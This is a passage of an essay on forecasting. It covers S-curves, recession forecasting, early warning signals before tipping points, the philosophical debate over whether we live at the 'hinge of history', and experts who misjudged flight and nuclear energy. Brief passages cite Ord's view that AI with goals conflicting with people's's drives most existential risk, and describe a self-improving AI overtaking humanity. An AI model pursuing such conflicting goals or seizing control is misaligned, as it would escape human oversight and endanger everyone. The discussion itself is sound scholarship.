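While the quantity is small compared with the ceiling, the term in brackets is close to 1, so the curve is nearly indistinguishable from exponential growth, which has no ceiling. The table shows a quantity that starts at 1 and would double every year if nothing limited it.

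| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 3% |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 11% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 51% |

The percentage difference between the curves roughly equals the share of the ceiling that the quantity has reached. If measurements are off by 10%, nobody can tell the two curves apart until around the seventh year, and by the tenth the S-curve is halfway to its ceiling. In practice it takes longer, because observers have to estimate the initial growth rate from the same data, and a slightly lower rate looks much like the beginning of a bend. Early data are even less useful for estimating the ceiling. A ceiling of 10,000 would delay the divergence by only a little over three years.

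A curve that keeps rising and one that levels off predict nearly the same early observations, so those observations are little evidence for one over the other, however well either fits. People who expect a trend to continue or to level off therefore need some other reason, such as knowledge of what limits it. This applies to current trends in AI capability too. Ricardo had such a reason for expecting economic growth to level off, but he was wrong because coal removed the limit.

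### Recognising and forecasting recessions

Recessions are a better test of change detection because they are common and economists have good monthly data. In the United States, a committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) decides when each one began and ended. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* lists how long the committee took to announce every turning point since 1980. It took 4 to 12 months to announce the start of a recession and 8 to 21 months to announce the end. The recession that began in July 1990 had been over for a month when the committee announced its start. The 2020 recession had also ended before the committee announced its start, and the 2001 recession ended in the same month as the announcement.

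The committee deliberately accepts long delays to avoid false alarms. It waits "long enough to avoid any doubt", and it has never had to change a date since its creation in 1978. It aims to produce an accurate chronology, and many people know that the economy is in trouble before it reports. But the lags do vary as the theory predicts. The shortest was four months, for the collapse of February to April 2020, because the drop was so large and widespread.

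Forecasters have a poor record of predicting recessions. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examines growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It counts any year in which output fell as a recession, which gives 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, a base rate of 11.7%. The table uses the average of private forecasts. Its last column, calculated from the paper's counts, gives the share of years with forecast growth that turned out to be recessions.

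| Forecast made in | Recessions forecast (of 153) | False alarms (of 1,153) | Recessions among years with no recession forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 11.4% |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 10.9% |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 | 5.8% |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 | 3.0% |

A forecast of growth made in April of the year before lowered the probability of a recession only from 11.7% to 11.4%, so it was hardly evidence against one. A forecast made in October of the year itself was informative, but by then most of the year was over. Forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) were about as bad. Mother Jones reports that between 1999 and 2014, an economy grew one year and shrank the next 220 times, and the IMF predicted none of these contractions in its April forecasts.

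These figures are somewhat unfair to the forecasters, who were asked for a single number. Someone who sees a 20% chance of a recession and an 80% chance of normal growth will still give a positive number as the average. The forecasters may therefore have thought a recession was possible, but anyone who heard only their number would have learned almost nothing about the danger.

An and colleagues consider whether forecasters lack the information to predict a recession or the incentive to do so. Someone who wrongly predicts a recession may lose more reputation than a correct prediction would earn, which would explain why there were so few false alarms. But forecasters also underestimated strong booms, where fear of a false alarm should matter less, and the researchers take this as some evidence that forecasters lack information. They also found that forecasters revise their numbers in small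 steps, which would delay recognition even after the news has arrived.

### Warning signs before a tipping point

Change detection can begin only once something has changed, but some researchers hope to find signs of a sudden shift beforehand. A shallow lake, for example, can stay clear for years while nutrients wash into it, then turn murky and stay murky even if the inflow returns to its earlier level. Dakos (2011) explains the theory in a chapter of *Expecting the Unexpected* based on a 2009 *Nature* review by Marten Scheffer and colleagues.

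The state of the lake is like a ball at the bottom of a valley. As conditions approach the tipping point, the valley becomes shallower and the ball rolls back more slowly after a small push, which is called *critical slowing down*. Researchers can seldom disturb a whole lake to see how fast it recovers, but weather and other events disturb it all the time, and slow recovery changes the measurements in two ways. Each value becomes more like the previous one (higher autocorrelation), and the fluctuations grow because the effects of successive shocks add up (higher variance). Random shocks with a variance of 1 produce fluctuations with a variance of 1.3 if half of each disturbance remains at the next measurement, and 5.3 if 90% remains.

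The best evidence that this works outside models comes from an experiment reported in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011). Researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to upset its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. The warning signs appeared more than a year before the shift was complete.

Most other support for these warning signs came from past collapses, and Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, object to how researchers chose them. They simulated animal populations in a constant environment, so that no population was approaching a tipping point. Some died out anyway, through an unlikely run of bad luck. In 266 such cases, variance and autocorrelation rose before the collapse more often than in the simulations as a whole. A population that dies out by chance has to fall far and fast,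 which produces the same pattern as slow recovery. Anyone who studied only the collapses would conclude that these signs had predicted them, even though moments earlier each population was still much more likely to recover than to die out.

Kern and colleagues guarded against this mistake by including calm years in their comparison. Experiments avoid it because researchers choose their cases before they know the outcome, but historical events like the Industrial Revolution can't be repeated as experiments. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, add that whole classes of systems always show the warning signs without having a tipping point. By contrast, *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that in systems with several interacting variables, the signs may emerge only very close to the tipping point, leaving little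 time to use them.

Recent tests on field data have mostly been disappointing. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined plankton records from nine lakes, the kind of system where the theory seemed most promising. Few of the abrupt changes they found were the type that should produce critical slowing down. Most indicators did no better than chance, and a machine-learning model built for the purpose performed poorly.

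*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, November 2026) reports a test on ten honeybee colonies in northern Italy. Five had heavy infestations of a parasitic mite and collapsed, and the other five received treatment and survived. Sensors recorded the temperature in each hive every 20 minutes. The researchers measured how often each indicator ranked a collapsing colony as more at risk than a surviving one, where chance would give 50%. The figure was 53% for variance and 38% for autocorrelation. The best indicator was a fall in average temperature, at 66%. These figures are imprecise because there were only 25 possible pairs of colonies.

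Their simulations suggest why the signs were of so little use. The modelled bee colonies did slow down before they collapsed, but the signs became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days of data, or more than four years. A colony infested with mites can collapse within one or two years.

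## Whether we live at the hinge of history

The statistical tests used on economies and lakes compare new data with older data from the same series. No such test applies to Parfit's claim, because it compares the present with all of human history, including the future. People who debate the claim argue instead about whether something about the present explains why it should decide so much, and how improbable it is that anyone would happen to live at such a time.

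### Danger and lock-in

MacAskill finds two worldviews behind the claim that we live at the hinge of history. One is the *time of perils* view, named after aphrase in the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). Sagan imagined planets where intelligent beings discover science and gain the power to save or take lives on an enormous scale. Some of these civilisations limit what they allow themselves to do and survive, while others perish. On this view, humanity entered its time of perils with nuclear weapons, and engineered pathogens may soon add to the danger. The view also holds that within a few centuries people will either have learned to control such technologies or have spread to other planets.

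Parfit held a version of the view that we live at the hinge of history, and Ord defends it at length in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe this century, meaning extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, at about one in six. He attributes almost two-thirds of that risk to AI that is more capable than people and has goals that conflict with theirs. Mogensen notes that Ord's case rests mainly on a comparison with the past, before nuclear weapons became the first human-made threat to exceed the natural risks to human survival.

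MacAskill points out that danger makes a century a hinge only if the danger is temporary and people can reduce it. A calculation shows why the danger must be temporary. Suppose the risk of extinction is one in six in this century and in every later one. Humanity can then expect to survive five more centuries, and removing this century's risk would add one. If the risk instead falls to one in 10 million per century after this one, humanity can expect to survive more than 8 million centuries, and removing this century's risk would add about 1.7 million.

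The other picture is the *value lock-in* view, that people will invent a technology that lets whoever is alive at the time keep their values in control of the future indefinitely. MacAskill associates it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In their account, an AI system becomes able to improve its own intelligence, uses each improvement to make the next, and may overtake all of humanity within days or weeks. The goals of that system, or of the people who control it, then determine everything that follows.

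The idea is older than the worry about AI. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* quotes a passage from *The Abolition of Man* in which C. S. Lewis imagined an age whose people could use eugenics and scientific education to make their descendants whatever they pleased. That age would be "the real master of the human species", and everyone born later would be weaker as a result. Lewis placed it, for the sake of argument, in the hundredth century. So someone can believe that lock-in will happen once and decide everything, and still doubt that it is close.

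### One planet and rapid growth

MacAskill concedes that two general facts about the present support the hinge claim, one of which is that everybody still lives on a single planet. If humanity spreads to other stars, most people who ever live will not be in this position. On one planet, a single disaster could wipe out humanity. One person can also reach almost anyone else almost instantly, whereas a message to the nearest other star system would take four years. And because the population is small compared with what it may become, any given sum of money is an unusually large share of the world's total wealth.

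MacAskill thinks the fact that humanity lives on only one planet should greatly raise people's initial estimate of the chance that we live at the hinge of history, but he sees limits to this argument. In a 2015 talk, Parfit gave a large asteroid as the simplest example of a danger that settling other planets would reduce. But the chance of such a collision is about one in 100 million a year, and astronomers have found all the near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across. A second planet would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence, which accounts for most of Ord's estimate of existential risk. Humanity may also stay on or near the Earth for tens of thousands of years, so living on one planet does not distinguish this century from later ones.

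The other fact is that the world economy has been growing by about 3.5% a year, a rate that can last for only a brief part of history. Even if it grew by only 2% a year, after 10,000 years there would be 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy, which is absurd. New technologies arrive quickly during this period of fast growth, so if a few inventions determine the future, people are more likely to make them now than in a slower period.

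MacAskill calls today's unusually fast growth the best argument that we live at the most influential time in history. Someone who gives only a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth should still give at least a 10% chance that it falls within the present 10,000 years. But spread evenly over the hundred centuries in that period, 10% comes to 0.1% per century. Fast growth also makes the distant future harder to shape, because long-term plans are harder to carry out when technology keeps changing.

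### The base-rate argument

Against these considerations MacAskill sets an argument from probability. It concerns a precise claim, that people now alive are among the very most influential out of an astronomical number who will ever live. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Before looking at any evidence, people should reason as if chance had picked them from everyone who will ever live.
2. If humanity has a long future, the number of people who will ever live is astronomical.
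3. So the prior probability of being among the most influential, meaning the probability before any evidence, is tiny.
4. The claim is also "fishy", because faulty reasoning could easily lead someone to believe it.
5. The evidence for it consists of informal arguments, which are too weak to overcome such a low prior.
6. So the claim is very probably false.

Philosophers call the first premise the *self-sampling assumption*, a term from Bostrom. It seems sensible in ordinary cases. For example, someone in Scotland who knows nothing about their own sense of humour should put their chance of being among the country's 100 funniest people at 100 in 5.4 million.

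For the second premise, MacAskill notes that the Earth will remain habitable for about a billion years. With only a billion people per century, there would be 10,000 trillion future people. If humanity also settled one star in a thousand across the galaxy, there would be a trillion trillion people. The prior probability of being among the million most influential people would then be one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of being dealt a royal flush three times in a row. Even with only a hundred trillion future people, it would be one in 100 million.

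A claim with a low prior can still be easy to believe. If somebody shuffles a pack of cards and deals it face up, the chance of getting that exact order is about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet everyone at the table rightly believes what they see. But if the cards come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace in each suit, people should suspect that nobody shuffled them. A shuffle is equally unlikely to produce either order, but the perfect order has another explanation that is not wildly improbable.

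MacAskill thinks that when people believe they live at the hinge of history, bad reasoning is a more likely explanation than their being right. If the prior probability of living at the hinge is one in 100 million, and there is a 1% chance of reasoning badly enough to believe it falsely, the belief is about a million times as likely to come from bad reasoning as to be correct.

People may overestimate the importance of their own time because current events are more vivid than past or future ones. Those who want more done to prevent extinction also have a motive to think the risk is high. The 2019 essay lists technologies that people feared too much, including trains and bicycles, though MacAskill calls these examples anecdotes and would like someone to study how often people overreact and underreact.

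To illustrate the effect of vividness, MacAskill quotes Li Si, a minister of the Chinese state of Qin in the third century BC. Li Si urged his king to destroy the rival lords and unify the world, telling him, "This is the one moment in ten thousand ages." This is an awkward example of a false alarm, because Qin did conquer its rivals, in 221 BC, and although the dynasty soon fell, later emperors ruled a unified China for much of the next two thousand years. The moment was decisive for China's form of government, even if it was not the hinge of all history. Li Si's words are still poor evidence, because an adviser who wanted the king to attack at once had reason to say them whether or not they were true.

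Finally, raising a probability from one in 100 million to one in 10 takes evidence with a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A barely significant randomised trial has a factor of around 3. MacAskill does not see why informal arguments about future technology should count for much more than such a trial, let alone 3 million times as much.

This step seems too quick, as MacAskill's own argument from growth shows. Ten thousand years are one part in 100,000 of the billion years the Earth has left, but someone who accepts the argument gives them a probability of 10%. One economic statistic and a few lines of reasoning thus produce a Bayes factor of about 11,000. The factor is so large because almost no other 10,000-year stretch could have such growth. An informal argument can therefore be powerful evidence if it identifies a feature that is relevant to influence and that the present has but nearly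 all other times lack.

### Mogensen on the size of the prior

Mogensen questions the tiny prior itself. Let N be the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or will live in the future. If N is known, the chance of being among the million most influential of them is 1/N. If N is uncertain, the chance under the self-sampling assumption is the average of 1/N over all possible values of N, written E(1/N). This can be very different from 1/E(N), which is 1 divided by the average value of N.

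Suppose humanity has either one century left or a million, with equal probability. The chance that this century is the most influential of those that remain is just over one half, because if only one century remains, it is certainly the most influential. An easy mistake is to divide one by the average number of remaining centuries, about 500,000, which gives a chance of only 1 in 500,000.

In Mogensen's example, there is a 10% chance that nobody will be born after the 7.7 billion people now alive. If so, each person's chance of being among the top million is 1 in 7,700. Multiplying by 10% gives 1 in 77,000. Longer futures add almost nothing to the total, however many people they contain. The result is about 13 trillion times as high as MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

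MacAskill has an answer to this in a correction he added to the 2019 essay in 2020. He explains that the claim at issue is both that the present is the most influential time and that an enormous future lies ahead. Nearly all of Mogensen's 1 in 77,000 comes from a future in which humanity dies out, which makes the second part false. Both calculations are right, but they answer different questions. Mogensen's question is better for someone deciding whether to work against extinction, because it does not assume that humanity survives.

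A smaller change also makes the prior much less extreme. MacAskill considers comparing people now alive only with those of the next thousand years, since nobody can count on passing resources on for longer than that. If 100 billion people live in that time, the chance of being among the top million is 1 in 100,000, and the Bayes factor needed to reach 10% falls from about 10 million to about 11,000. MacAskill replies that this also weakens the evidence, because living on one planet and growing fast distinguish the coming millennium from later ones but hardly distinguish this generation from the next few.

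### Ord's alternative prior

Toby Ord argued in a comment beneath the 2019 essay that its conclusion depends mostly on the choice of prior, and that giving every century an equal chance is the wrong choice. Extinction and lock-in can each happen only once, and if either happens early, it rules out anything comparable later. The chance that such an event first happens in a given century should therefore fall as one looks further ahead.

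To put a number on this, Ord uses Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for events whose underlying probability is unknown. If something has not happened in n periods, the rule gives it this chance of happening in the next one:

chance in the next period = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If none of them contained a decisive event, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of one in the next century at 1 in 2,002. Ord thinks history is better measured in human lives than in years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so by that measure the next century is about a twentieth as long as history so far, and the chance rises to about 5%. A slightly different version of the rule, which Ord prefers, halves these figures. With either version, ordinary evidence could easily raise the probability above 10%.

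MacAskill objects to the rule on three grounds. It gives odd results for other superlatives: the first person who ever lived would have had to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even knowing that billions would follow. If only three people ever lived, their chances of being the most influential would add up to 75%, although one of them must be. The answer also depends heavily on when one starts counting. Starting with the Industrial Revolution gives a much higher figure than starting with the first mammals.

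The rule would also have led people to expect a decisive event long ago. Applied century by century, it gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that 2,000 centuries would pass without one. Ord admits that this counts against the rule but does not think it is a refutation.

Ord and MacAskill are partly talking about different things, as MacAskill noticed. Ord's prior is for an event, such as extinction or lock-in, and MacAskill's is for a person's rank in influence among all people. Ord would not use the rule for strength or beauty, where later people can still break a record. But if humanity did die out this century, it would be unsurprising if this century turned out to be the most influential. So a prior that makes it almost impossible for this century to be the most influential also makes extinction this century almost impossible, and Ord thinks no argument from probability alone should be able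 to establish that.

The historical record does not clearly support either side. According to another comment on the essay, a uniform prior would have made it seem far too unlikely that the first 10,000 years of agriculture would lead to the modern world. But priors like Ord's would have made it seem too unlikely that this would take so long. MacAskill agreed in the discussion that earlier generations deserve more weight and disputed only how much. The 2020 paper calls Ord's proposal "a red herring", arguing that the advantages of living early belong with the evidence and not in the prior. It makes no difference to the final probability where someone counts these advantages, as long as they do count them.

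### Shlegeris on living early

In one reply to MacAskill's 2019 essay, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris questions its assumption that civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years. If every century is equally dangerous, this implies an extinction risk of about one in a billion per century. Shlegeris suggests that nuclear weapons alone might pose a risk of 0.1%, about a million times higher. MacAskill has since reworded the argument so that it no longer relies on this assumption, and Shlegeris accepts that his objection does not apply to the new version.

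Shlegeris also argues that people can reason in the opposite direction, because they know more about present dangers than about how long humanity will last. If the risk is 0.1% in this century and every century is alike, humanity will probably not survive for more than about a thousand centuries. Someone who insists that the present is not special should therefore doubt the long future on which the tiny prior depends.

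Shlegeris's main objection is that the hinge claim is suspicious because it places us so early in history. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, anyone alive today is among roughly the first 100 billion, and the chance of that was about one in 10 trillion. MacAskill already accepts this coincidence by assuming a long future. If a tenth of all the people born so far are alive now, being alive in the most influential century is only ten times as surprising as being among those first 100 billion.

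It is also not strange for early times to matter most, because a small population on one planet is easier to wipe out than a civilisation spread over many galaxies, some parts of which can never affect one another. On this view, people who find their situation too special to be true should conclude that the future is probably short, or that they are deeply mistaken about where they are. The 2019 essay considers one possible mistake of this kind, in which people who seem to be at the hinge are living in a simulation that their descendants are running to study that period.

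The objection greatly reduces what people have to infer to conclude that they live at a hinge, though it does not show that they do. They can see fairly directly that they live early, since there is no sign of an older or larger human civilisation. Once they grant that humanity is young and may have an immense future, they still have to infer that its decisive period comes near the beginning, but that does not require a Bayes factor in the millions.

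### The inductive argument

MacAskill has another argument that does not depend on any prior. People's influence has grown over time, mainly because they have gained more knowledge and better opportunities. Knowledge will probably keep growing, so later people will probably be more influential than those alive now.

An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that mice grew out of piles of straw. They knew of hardly any threats to human survival and could not have prevented one. Many of their moral beliefs were terrible by today's standards. MacAskill would therefore much rather that someone in 1600 had passed money on to the present than tried to improve the distant future directly. The same holds to a lesser degree for someone in 1920 or 1970. Scientists worked out the idea of a nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and philosophers paid little attention to the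 ethics of future populations until Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984.

The practical conclusion was to save money for later. At a real return of 5% a year, it would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years, and better-informed people could then spend it. MacAskill remarks that Parfit's belief in the hinge is in tension with Parfit's view that secular ethics is at a very early stage and may still make great progress.

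Mogensen objects that the argument implies that people now alive are more influential than everyone before them, which is itself surprising by MacAskill's standards. At least 100 billion people have lived so far, so the prior chance of being among the million most influential is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen also objects that MacAskill mostly compares the present with the past and says little to show that people in 1600, say, were more influential than those in 1200.

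The claim that earlier people had less influence is also odd, since their actions shaped everyone who came later. MacAskill can make it only because the definition of influence counts direct spending and excludes investment. But he counts using one's time to increase the number of people who want to do good impartially as investment, while founding a religion that shapes values for centuries seems to count as direct spending. Mogensen cannot find a principle that separates the two. A natural one would be that investment aims at distant benefits, but then all work for the long-term future would be investment, with no direct spending left to compare it with.

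Mogensen doubts that ignorance reduces influence, and the same doubt applies to moral errors. Someone with bad values in 1600 may have had excellent opportunities but not wanted to take them. Mogensen suggests judging past people by what they would have done if they had tried to do the most good. This rescues much of the argument, but not the distinction between spending and investing.

That distinction matters because even a clear upward trend in influence may not favour saving. Suppose a unit of resources could do 1 unit of good in 1600, whether someone spent or invested it, and can do 10 units today either way. Influence has risen tenfold, but this gives no reason to prefer investing. To choose, people need to know how the gap between the good done by spending and by investing has changed, and MacAskill does not estimate that.

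Shlegeris accepts that influence may be rising now but doubts that the rise can continue for long. Part of it comes from growing dangers that people can reduce, and if those dangers kept growing, there would be no long future to influence. If humanity lasts, the risk must eventually fall to nearly zero, so influence probably peaks fairly soon. This is compatible with MacAskill's view that the most influential people are yet to be born, but they might be born within decades.

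### Karnofsky and the most important century

Holden Karnofsky bases his argument in "The Most Important Century", a 2021 series of essays, on the pace of change. The last few million years, which include all of human history, were more eventful than the several billion before them, and the last few hundred years were more eventful than the millions before those. The economy is growing faster than at almost any earlier time, and it cannot keep growing this fast for another 10,000 years. If growth speeds up again, as it has before, humanity could approach the limits of what is technologically possible within this century. Karnofsky thinks AI that can do the work of scientists and engineers could cause this acceleration.

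Karnofsky's argument picks out a particular century, unlike MacAskill's argument from growth. MacAskill's requires only that rapid growth must end, which everyone can accept. Karnofsky's also requires growth to accelerate first. We can't tell from past growth alone whether it will, just as we can't tell from the early part of an S-curve where the ceiling is. His argument depends on whether AI can remove the limit that the supply of human researchers places on new ideas.

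Karnofsky's argument also depends on lasting effects, because a century could transform everyday life and still leave later people free to change course. In the title of a later essay, he calls lock-in, the idea that the effects will last, a "weak point" of his series.

### How MacAskill's view has changed

In the 2019 essay, MacAskill's final estimate of the probability that this is the most influential century was between 0.1% and 1%, though he wrote that the range "feels very made-up and very unstable". In a 2025 podcast interview, Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, asked MacAskill what he now made of that scepticism.

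MacAskill contrasted the *outside view*, which relies on base rates and long-run trends, with the *inside view*, which relies on how a particular situation works. In January 2020, the outside view gave reason to expect that life would go on as usual, while anyone who took the exponential growth of the coronavirus seriously could see that it would not. Since writing the essay, MacAskill had informally tracked which approach predicted better, and thought the inside view had repeatedly been more accurate, on the pandemic, the arrival of vaccines, the growth of solar power and progress in AI.

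This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody counted the inside-view predictions that failed. Ecologists who studied only collapsed populations made a similar mistake about warning signs. MacAskill regretted not making the comparison more formally and acknowledged that most superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, did not share these views.

MacAskill also argued from investment in AI, which does not rely on a track record. Investment is rising so fast that AI is going from a tiny part of the economy to a large one, and this can happen only once. Progress over the next five to ten years should therefore be unusually fast compared with any other decade. In 2020, MacAskill had objected that the general argument from growth could not distinguish the present from the centuries around it. The argument from investment avoids this objection if AI matters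 as much as MacAskill now thinks.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this pace, it imagines the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. The United States drops the first atomic bomb three months after starting the project to build it, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

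The resulting problems, which the paper calls "forks in the road of human progress", include new weapons, seizures of power and the legal status of digital minds. In 2020, MacAskill recommended leaving resources to wiser successors, but the 2025 paper argues that some problems cannot wait even for superintelligent advisers, because they will arise before such advisers exist or because the chance to solve them will have passed by then. For example, an agreement to share power may be possible only while nobody knows who will hold it.

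In 2026 MacAskill was still asking when resources do the most good, but he now applied this idea of influence to years instead of millennia. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, he and Mia Taylor compare how much people can achieve if human-level AI arrives soon with how much they can achieve if it arrives later. They recommend weighting the probability of each case by the good that people could do in it. Other 2026 articles on Forethought's *William MacAskill* page propose an international project to build advanced AI and a global convention to govern an intelligence explosion.

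MacAskill's view has changed a great deal, both on how unusual the present is and on what to do about it. In his answer to Wiblin, he gave more weight to evidence about one technology and less to the presumption that the present is ordinary. But he did not withdraw the base-rate argument or give a new probability for the 2020 claim.

### How much evidence it would take

The table shows how strong the evidence would have to be to raise several of the priors in this debate to a probability of 10%. The figures differ so much partly because the priors do not all concern the same claim.

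| Claim | Prior | Bayes factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill: among the top million of a trillion trillion people | 1 in a million trillion | about 10¹⁷ |
| MacAskill: among the top million of a hundred trillion people | 1 in 100 million | about 11 million |
| Mogensen: among the top million still to come, with a 10% chance that this generation is the last | 1 in 77,000 | about 8,600 |
| Ord: a decisive event this century, measuring history in centuries | 1 in 2,002 | about 220 |
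| Ord: the same event, measuring history in human lives | 1 in 20 | about 2 |

The result depends so much on the choice of prior that the prior alone cannot settle the question. Someone unsure which prior to use also cannot safely adopt the lowest, because if they give Ord's 5% even a one in ten chance of being right, their prior for a decisive event this century is already at least 0.5%.

A strong sense of living at a turning point does little to settle whether one is. The 2019 essay supposes that people at the real hinge would certainly have apparently good evidence of it, and that people in one other century out of a hundred would too. That gives a Bayes factor of 100, but one in a hundred is too low. The essay names the beginnings of Christianity and Islam, the Reformation, the start of industrialisation and the world wars as times when people could have thought they were at the hinge.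 If ten centuries in a hundred seemed decisive to those living in them, the factor is 10. If the evidence is only that *somebody* says so, the factor is close to 1, since somebody has probably said so in most centuries.

The reasons people can give for thinking they live at a turning point matter more than how strongly they feel it. John Adams, later the second US president, wrote that the institutions Americans were creating would last for thousands of years, and that if they began badly they would return to the right path only by accident. He had a specific reason, that new institutions are easier to shape than old ones. According to the essay, people at pivotal moments could not have known it, though some of the American founders may have been an exception.

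Unlike Li Si or Adams, people today can point to weapons that could kill a large part of humanity and to a world economy that doubles about every twenty years. These facts show that the present is unusual, but whether it is decisive depends on what particular technologies will be able to do, and how soon. Few people can judge that for themselves, so most have to rely on experts.

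## When experts said a breakthrough was far off

Experts have sometimes badly misjudged how far off a technology was. In the two best-known cases, powered flight and nuclear energy, eminent people said it was impossible or distant only a few years before someone achieved it. Later writers have embellished both stories, and the experts' actual statements support a narrower lesson.

### Powered flight

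In November 1908, according to the collection Aviation Quotations, the American inventor Wilbur Wright told the Aéro Club de France that in 1901 he had said to his brother Orville that "men would not fly for 50 years". The brothers flew in 1903. There are two other versions of the remark, and all three are recollections from after the event. In another account, quoted in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, Wilbur remembered predicting that people would fly one day, but not within the brothers' lifetime. Orville remembered "Not within a thousand years", and Time has printed the thousand years as a direct quotation from Wilbur. Wilbur's own two versions roughly agree, since he was 34 in 1901 and a lifetime meant about another fifty years.

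Wilbur Wright had reason to be gloomy. The brothers' 1901 glider produced less lift than they had calculated, and they suspected that the published figures they relied on were wrong. Octave Chanute, an engineer who followed the field, told them that nobody had done better, but they considered the experiments a failure. Chanute then invited Wilbur to address a society of engineers. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, preparing the speech made Wilbur review everything that had happened. That autumn the brothers measured lift for themselves in a small wind tunnel.

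Wilbur's remark was therefore a private estimate made in disappointment, and it reassured nobody. He knew as much about the problem as anyone alive, yet he could not tell that he was within months of removing a main obstacle.

The public case against flight came from people who knew less. In *Is the Airship Coming?*, a magazine article of September 1901, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that doubling a flying machine's scale multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four. Small machines therefore have the advantage, and Newcomb concluded that the first successful one would "carry nothing heavier than an insect". To carry a man, he argued, inventors would have to discover "some new metal or some new force".

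Newcomb's geometry is right, and the Wrights had seen its effect as boys, when they built larger and larger copies of a toy helicopter and found that the larger ones flew worse. But lift also grows with the square of speed, so a machine with every dimension doubled can support itself by flying about 41% faster, if its engine is powerful enough. Newcomb had shown that flight gets harder with size, but he never calculated the size at which it became impossible with the engines and materials of his day. He also wrote that a flying machine would fall "like a wounded bird" if its machinery stopped, but the Wrights had glided 389 feet without an engine the month before.

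Newcomb's most famous line, that flight is "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible", may not be his. Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* notes that people always repeat it without a source. His sourced statements are more careful. In October 1903 he wrote that past experience did not prove that flight would fail, and that people would quite likely discover natural forces in the twentieth century that could carry them between continents. But a book he published in 1906 still contained the claim that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces could achieve this. When a pilot flew from St. Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* (1911) pointed out that the machine used no new force or material, and wondered what Newcomb would have said.

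On 9 October 1903, a New York Times editorial writer mocked the failure of a flying machine built by the scientist Samuel Langley and estimated, from the evolution of wings, that a working one might take one to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew 69 days later, according to EAA's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule*. Orville Wright's diary entry for the day of the editorial, quoted in a blog post by Appell (2011), reads "We started assembly today." The editorial writer was no expert and was partly joking, so the episode is weak evidence about expert judgement. It does show how hard it was to know which inventors to watch. Langley had received more than $50,000 from the government, while the Wrights' first powered machine cost less than $1,000.

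### Rutherford's "moonshine"

In 1932, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory, and newspapers promised boundless energy. Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, responded in a speech to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester on 11 September 1933. In the version quoted in *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), he said that anyone who claimed people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine.

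Newspapers reported this differently. The London Times, as quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), reported that Rutherford called the process a "very poor and inefficient way of producing energy", which is a judgement on one method. The cable that reached New Zealand omitted that qualification. The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), under the words "A theory exploded", reported that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine.

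Rutherford's reason was that the experiments used more energy than they released. Each lithium nucleus that split released about 17 million electronvolts, far more than the energy of the proton that hit it, but only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. If each proton carried a million electronvolts, the experimenters used about six million times as much energy as they got back. Albert Einstein had the same doubt, and according to Atomic Archive's *Moonshine* he compared the method to shooting in the dark at scarce birds.

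The usual correction of the legend, that Rutherford spoke only of the means then available, may be too generous to him. In the passage of the speech that A. S. Eve printed in a 1939 biography, Rutherford also says that people are "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough to make it commercially useful.

The historian John Jenkin goes further in Rutherford's defence. According to Backreaction's summary, Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew there might be ways to release nuclear energy, especially with neutrons, and played down the prospect to postpone a dreadful weapon. Some of Rutherford's statements fit this account. In 1916 he said publicly that he hoped nobody would manage to release the energy until people had learned to live in peace. Around 1930 he told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the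 country's defence. In a 1936 lecture he said that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities", if someone could find a cheap way to produce them in quantity.

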